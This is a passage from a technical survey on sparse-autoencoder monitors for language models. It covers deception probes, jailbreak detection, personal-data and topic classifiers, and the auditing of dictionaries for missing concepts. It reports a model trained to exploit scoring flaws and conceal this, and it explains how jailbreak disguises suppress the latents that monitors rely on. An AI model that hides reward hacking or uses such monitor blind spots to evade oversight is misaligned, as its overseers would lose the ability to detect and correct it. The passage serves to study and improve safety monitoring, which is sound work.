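Linear probes on another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, did about as well as the best latent. In the later version of the study, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report AUROCs above 0.95 for probes trained on the pretend-to-be-dishonest questions. These results show no sign of a large reading failure, though a proper check would compare probes and latents on the same model. They also found that the two good latents could not be used to make the model lie less, whereas Bal's silent latents could be used for steering but not for detection.

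Choosing latents from data can also mislead in another way, as shown by an informal analysis of a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Across 3,573 pairs of replies, 43 of 65,536 latents were reliably more active when the model concealed its aim than when it confessed. Two of them responded to stock phrases, such as the model describing itself as an AI or praising the user's question. A monitor built on these latents might catch this model's evasions, but it would also flag many harmless replies and could miss a model that conceals things in a different style. The difference also disappeared when the analysis averaged over the whole conversation instead of the reply alone.

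A monitor with an AUROC near 1 can still have poor recall when false alarms must be kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for deception by AI agents that use software tools. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as the model processed records of the agents' actions, and it identified falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of falsification cases. At a stricter threshold that flagged only 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. The honesty latent with an AUROC of 0.967 could have a similar weakness, so its recall at a realistic threshold needs to be measured before it is used.

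### Personal data and topics

SAEs have done better at detecting personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The monitor finds personally identifiable information so that Rakuten can filter it out. Probes on SAE latents generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. By Goodfire's account, the SAE probes performed about as well as a language model acting as a judge and cost 15 to 500 times less.

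This result seems to conflict with the one on harmful intent, since moving from synthetic to real data also means classifying unfamiliar examples. The type of concept may explain the difference. Names, addresses and telephone numbers are common in ordinary text and appear in particular tokens, so a dictionary is likely to have latents for them. Harmful intent can depend on the meaning of a whole request. Smith and colleagues note that in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE classifiers also did better on simple tasks for which the dictionary had one highly relevant latent.

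How a classifier combines tokens can also affect its results. In Anthropic's test on bioweapons prompts, classifiers on latents had a slight advantage over classifiers on raw activations when they used each latent's highest activation in the prompt. This lets a classifier pick up evidence scattered over many tokens. But Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results from raw activations with a better method of combining tokens, so the advantage may not come from the dictionary.

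Topic monitoring gives a cleaner comparison because Mallagundla and Patel trained the same classifiers with and without JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. The table shows the results on Gemma 3 4B for the latents that differed most between topics, as F1 scores out of 100 averaged over the topics.

| Classifier | Score, latents | Score, raw activations | Parameters, latents | Parameters, raw activations |
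|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5 | 97.5 | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

The SAE made the monitor smaller but no more accurate. The reduction is also smaller than it looks in the table, because a monitor on latents needs the encoder directions of the latents it uses, which add 3.8 million parameters. With these included, the transformer version has about 5.2 million parameters, compared with 7.6 million without the SAE. The SAE still lets an engineer look up what each input means, which isn't possible with raw activations.

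The choice of latents mattered far more than whether the classifier used an SAE. Picking the latents with the largest total strength lowered the recurrent classifier's score by about nine points on the test data. The difference was larger on replies that Gemma wrote itself, where the classifier assigned only 69 per cent of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about, compared with 95 per cent when topic labels helped to choose the latents. A weakness that looks modest on test data can therefore grow once the monitor is in use. In this case, the weakness came from the selection of latents rather than the dictionary.

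Mallagundla and Patel also inserted jokes and small talk into the test conversations. The classifiers had no category for text outside the seven topics, so they had to assign each of these passages to one of the seven. Most did so with lower confidence, which an engineer could use as a warning. But one convolutional version was about as confident on the inserted text as on the real topics. A monitor can therefore score well on a fixed list of concepts and still not react to something outside the list.

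### Latents that a disguise turns down

A simple monitor raises an alarm when a latent fires. A jailbreak can evade it by lowering the activity of the latents that a plain harmful request would trigger. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared latents for harmful requests on their own and inside a jailbreak, reading only the tokens of the request itself. Those tokens were the same in both versions, so any difference in the latents came from the surrounding text. A latent counted as relevant if the jailbreak consistently raised or lowered its activity.

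The researchers then used these differences to defend against jailbreaks. While the model processed a disguised request, they shifted the relevant latents back towards their values for the plain request, which was more likely to trigger the model's safety training. They tested this on four models with 12 standard jailbreaks and one that adapts to the model under attack. On all four models, it balanced safety and general usefulness better than a similar shift calculated from raw activations, including against attacks not used to select the latents. A strong effect often required shifting tens or hundreds of latents, so the evidence of a disguise is probably spread across too many latents for one or two to capture it.

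This result is encouraging for SAEs, but it concerns steering. To detect a disguised request from suppressed latents, a monitor needs an expected activation for comparison, and it doesn't have the plain version of the request. A classifier could learn which latents are usually active in text on a dangerous subject and flag text on that subject where they are inactive. It would then need many harmless examples on the same subject to avoid flagging harmless material such as chemistry lessons. Absorption can also keep a latent inactive when nothing is disguised. The honesty latent in *Among Us* may be a simpler case. If it activates more for crewmates than for impostors, as its label suggests, low activation is the warning sign.

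The activation function should affect how suppression looks to a monitor, although nobody seems to have measured this. Suppose a disguise lowers a latent's score from 1.2 to 0.9. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, the reading drops from 1.2 to zero, so a moderate change looks like absence. With an L1 penalty of 0.5, the reading drops from 0.7 to 0.4 by the earlier calculation, and the latent stays visible. In a TopK SAE, the latent could read zero even if its score stayed at 1.2, provided the disguise activated enough stronger latents on the same token. A monitor that reads pre-activations could distinguish these cases.

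### No controlled comparison of designs

In these tests, the SAE design changed only when the model changed. Smith and colleagues and Mallagundla and Patel used JumpReLU. Kantamneni and colleagues used JumpReLU on Gemma and TopK on Llama, while Assogba and colleagues used JumpReLU on two Gemma models, TopK on Llama and BatchTopK on Qwen. A difference between two of these results could come from the model, the SAE's training text, its L0 or its width as easily as from its activation function. The reading failure on harmful intent was therefore shown only for particular JumpReLU dictionaries, and another design might have done better, worse or the same.

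None of the 2026 studies described here compares how well sparse autoencoders with different activation functions detect harmful intent or deception in the same model. Zhu and colleagues' HarmBench test compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on the same layers, but it measured how well their latents could steer a model towards safer answers.

Smith and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for their work on dense latents, using the same layer of the same model as in their harmful-intent test. Repeating that test on these SAEs at equal L0 would not be hard, and it would show whether the activation function changes how much of the harmful-intent signal an SAE preserves.

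## How to find out that a dictionary is missing a concept

Smith and colleagues used thousands of labelled prompts and a linear probe for comparison to discover that Gemma Scope's dictionaries lose part of the signal for harmful intent. The usual quality scores would probably not have revealed this loss. A rare concept has little effect on explained variance. Interpretability scores are based on a random sample of live latents, so they miss any concept that has no latent. Probing benchmarks test for particular concepts, but mostly common ones such as professions, languages and news topics.

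### High scores without the right directions

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much such scores depend on what an SAE has learned. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs whose decoder or encoder directions stayed fixed at random values, which they call frozen baselines. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On each test, the best baseline came close to a fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, the attribute-separation test described earlier. No single baseline did well on everything, as these results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show:

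| Version | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training does have some benefit. Across two designs, two models and three layers, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on probing and 20 on causal editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

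The baselines are also only partly random, because freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, and a monitor uses only the encoder's output. Under the milder restriction, a decoder direction can still reach a cosine similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept at right angles to its starting point. The scores hardly fell even though this is well below the 0.8 that counted as recovery in the synthetic tests, so the scores are poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right direction for any particular concept.

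In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin damaged two copies of a good dictionary, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, to see which tests would detect the damage. One copy had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original.

| Test | Original | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
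|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing with five latents, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Attribute separation | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not affect the probing and interpretability tests because they never use it. The shuffle does no harm to a monitor that uses only latent activations, but it would mislead an auditor who searches for a concept by decoder direction. The result for random weights is more troubling because they scored about 0.74 in probing, where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.74 is therefore little evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

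Spurious correlation removal detected both kinds of damage but did not reliably rank better dictionaries higher. Chanin built a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most frequent features of SynthSAEBench, with exact directions and activations. At its standard setting, the test ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched off 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). Matryoshka's first place on this test in SAEBench and AbsTopK's large gain on it therefore deserve little weight.

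Small differences can also be noise. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores in one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, needs a difference of only 0.004. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

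### Where the signal disappears

An engineer who suspects that a dictionary is missing a concept can train the same type of probe on the signal at each stage of the SAE and see where detection drops. Smith and colleagues ran a short version of this test when they compared raw activations with reconstructions. A fuller version adds the pre-activations, the latents and the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$.

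The pre-activations need some care. They are a linear function of the model activation plus a constant, and an SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. For almost any trained encoder, a linear probe $w \cdot x$ on the raw activation therefore has an exact counterpart $v \cdot p$ on the pre-activations, where $v$ solves

$$W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}\, v = w$$

So a probe that reads every pre-activation should do as well as the raw probe once it learns a constant offset. If it does worse, it probably has too little training data for so many inputs. The comparison becomes informative when the probe can read only as many latents as the monitor would, say 20. The engineer should choose these 20 by their pre-activations, since a latent that the activation function sets to zero would never stand out by its activations.

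Suppose the engineer has held back 200 labelled cases of harmful intent and sets every probe's alarm level so that it flags 1 per cent of harmless text. The results, invented for illustration, might look like this:

| What the probe reads | Cases caught | Recall | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model activation | 190 | 95% | – |
| Pre-activations of 20 latents | 170 | 85% | 10 points |
| Activations of the same 20 latents | 120 | 60% | 25 points |

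The encoder accounts for 10 points of the loss, because the directions of these 20 latents do not fully cover the concept. The activation function accounts for the other 25. With 200 cases, the 95 per cent margin on the last recall figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points. The margins on the two losses depend on how many individual cases changed. If the activation function lost 50 cases and recovered none, the margin on the 25 points is about 6, and by the same method the margin on the encoder's 10 points is about 4. The harmless examples matter too. With 1,000 of them, only ten false alarms fix the alarm level, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

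The engineer can use the 50 cases lost at the last step to find out what went wrong. If the scores in a JumpReLU SAE lie just below the threshold, the monitor could read the pre-activations instead. In a TopK SAE, the engineer can check how many latents ranked above the monitored ones, since rank interference would explain why those latents did not fire. If a more specific latent fired on the same tokens, absorption is the likely cause. To test for this, the engineer can reselect 20 latents, this time by their activations, and retrain the probe. If recall returns to 85 per cent, the dictionary still represents the concept and the monitor was reading the wrong latents. If recall stays near 60 per cent even with a well-trained probe on all the latents, the problem lies in the dictionary.

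A probe that reads more latents can help explain the 10 points lost in the encoder. If recall rises steadily as the probe reads 50 and then 100 pre-activations, the encoder has spread the concept over many latents, as it tends to do with concept manifolds.

High recall from a probe on the reconstruction error suggests that the dictionary is missing a concept only if recall from the latents is low. An L1 SAE that shrinks a signal from 3.0 to 2.5, for example, leaves 0.5 in the error on every token where the concept appears. A probe on the error could then detect the concept perfectly, even though the latent also detects it every time.

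This procedure requires labelled examples that resemble the inputs the monitor will receive. In Smith and colleagues' test, an engineer who tried only familiar jailbreaks would have found almost nothing wrong. A low score for the raw probe doesn't show whether the dictionary is missing the concept, because the concept may be represented in another layer or in a form that no linear probe can read.

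### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error can be useful even without labels, because it contains whatever the dictionary failed to represent. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error for published JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear regression on the model activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, so the error is not purely random noise. Another regression predicted between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length for most layers. They infer that the SAEs largely fail to learn whole regions of the activation space. Shrinkage can't explain this, because the predicted errors pointed in rather different directions from the activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

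They divide the error into a linear part, which the regression predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. A concept with no latent should end up mainly in the linear part. If its direction is at right angles to those in the dictionary, the error contains the concept at full strength wherever it occurs. If a concept has a latent but a threshold sets its weak signals to zero, more of its error should be nonlinear. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, for example, a signal of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.9, while a signal of 1.2 leaves none, and no straight line fits that pattern. These expectations follow from how the autoencoders calculate their outputs, and the researchers did not test them for individual concepts.

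Their results suggest that missing concepts are more common in the linear part. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The linear part's SAE left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other part's SAE, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. An engineer could use such an SAE to look for omissions, because its latents describe what the original dictionary left out. Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the model uses some of what the dictionary omits.

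A wider dictionary removes only some of these omissions. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of decoder directions. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder accounts for little of it. They did not compare activation functions, and the size of an error is not enough to identify the concept in it.

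### A second dictionary as a check

Another way to find omissions is to train the SAE again and look for latents that the old dictionary lacks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. Two TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Even when they compared nine Pythia SAEs, on average about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

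Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The closest match in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. A monitor for such citations could have used the latent in the first SAE, but the second SAE may not have had a suitable one.

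The sparsity rule affects how much the runs differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights, and repeated the comparison for other designs. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, again with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. The table shows how many latents had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and how many had a match in at most 5 per cent.

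| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in nearly all runs | Latents in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1 and Gated SAEs more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs, but a consistent SAE can still miss concepts. The L1 design had one of the lowest detection scores on SynthSAEBench, and all its runs may omit the same concepts. Retraining can reveal only omissions that vary from run to run.

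The latents that rarely reappeared in other runs fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the consistent ones, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less. But a safety monitor may need to detect rare concepts that have little effect on average loss. More training helped, but after 10 billion tokens about 8 per cent of the TopK latents still appeared in almost no other run.

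An unmatched latent doesn't prove that the other dictionary lacks the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the inconsistent latents of different runs occupied much the same subspace but divided it differently. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs had found similar subspaces. A concept with no matching latent may therefore still be readable from a group of latents, and a probe on all of them would show whether it is. The researchers caution that this may not explain every inconsistent latent.

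If the latent for a concept turns up in a quarter of runs, five runs have a 76 per cent chance of containing it at least once, and ten runs have a 94 per cent chance. Training several dictionaries is therefore a reasonable way to search for a concept. It also guards against latents that are easy to describe but reflect nothing the model has learned, which interpretability scores can't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, some latents still received good descriptions, but the share that consistently reappeared across runs was much smaller than for a trained model.

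Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a more direct test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented the information and now counts it twice. On GPT-2, latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE mostly improved the reconstruction, so the researchers used that threshold to sort latents quickly. For Gemma Scope they used 0.4.

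The 0.7 rule can misclassify a combination of known concepts as a new one. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a latent combines three equally strong, orthogonal concepts, its cosine similarity with each is only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary had all three. Checking the reconstruction avoids most such mistakes, much as latent scaling checks a crosscoder's labels against the activations. The same method could compare a JumpReLU dictionary with a TopK dictionary of equal size and L0, although Leask and colleagues mainly used it to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

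### Planted concepts

Experimenters can easily plant concepts in synthetic data, which gives a test a known answer and lets them check the test itself. The SynthSAEBench data contain 12,288 features beyond the 4,096 most frequent ones, and Chanin assumed that a dictionary with 4,096 latents would have none for these rarer features. A good test of dictionary quality should then respond to quality for the frequent features but not for the rest. Probing with four latents did this fairly well, with a rank correlation with the accuracy of the dictionary's directions of 0.76 for the frequent features and 0.23 for the rest. Targeted perturbation, with 100 latents switched off, had correlations of 0.46 and 0.75, so it was more sensitive to quality for the features assumed to have no latents.

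In real models, researchers have planted behaviours through fine-tuning, as in the tests of crosscoders on models with known quirks. An engineer could also plant a direction without changing the model, by adding it to a small share of the activations before training the SAE. Repeating this at several strengths and frequencies would show roughly how rare and how faint a concept can be before the dictionary misses it. No study described here has compared activation functions this way on a real model. The results would give an optimistic limit, because an artificial direction that is perfectly straight and unrelated to other concepts would probably be easier to learn than deception.

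### Checking that a latent reads its concept

Finding a latent with the right direction is not enough, since it may never fire. Bal therefore recommends three further measurements. The cheapest is the fired fraction, the share of examples containing the concept on which the latent is active. The next is ablation specificity, which asks whether switching the latent off affects this concept more than others:

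$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in the output for this concept}}{\text{average change in the outputs for other concepts}}$$

A value near 1 means the intervention disturbed everything about equally. The last measurement is the same ratio for the rise in output when the latent is forced on in text without the concept. It tests steering, which is separate from detection.

In the well-trained synthetic SAE, the median ablation specificity was 134, so most matched latents represented their features. A deliberately poor SAE had a median of 68, with much wider uncertainty. Matching latents to features by cosine similarity was also less informative in the poor SAE, the kind of dictionary that most needs an audit. Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.47 in the poor SAE, compared with 0.86 in the good one.

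Bal's claim that up to 77 per cent of recovered features had latents that never fired needs correcting. In the original run of the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest latents never fired, but only one of those 17 met the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.90. In a later run, three of the 18 latents that met the threshold (17 per cent) never fired, so an auditor still needs to check whether matching latents fire.

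The results for GPT-2 small are weaker. The seven matched latents had a median ablation specificity of 1.63, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 5.34. This could mean that the latents are not specific, or that eight prompts per concept and a few typical words are too crude a measure. Eight prompts are also too few to measure the fired fraction reliably. A latent that fires on 31 per cent of true cases would fire on none of the eight about 5 per cent of the time. If a latent fired on none of 200 examples, that would rule out any rate above about 1.5 per cent.

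A probe may find a signal that is present in the model's activations but that the model never uses. Such a signal can still make a good alarm on familiar text, but it could stop tracking the behaviour when circumstances change. Ablation tests whether the model uses a latent's direction by switching the latent off and checking whether the output changes in the expected way. Even if it does, the latent may not fire on every case, so an engineer also needs to measure recall.

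### Concepts nobody has listed

Probes, planted concepts and Bal's measurements require someone to name the concept first. Retraining, stitching and SAEs trained on the error do not, but they yield only candidates, which a person has to recognise and test with labelled examples. The list of candidates may also never be complete. Paulo and Belrose found that the number of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

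Comparing dictionaries also can't reveal a concept that all of them omit. Large and small SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens, which suggests that they share some omissions. Those tokens are easy to find because the reconstruction error can be measured on every token. An engineer with no more concepts to test could read the passages with the largest errors, relative to the size of the activation, and look for something they have in common.
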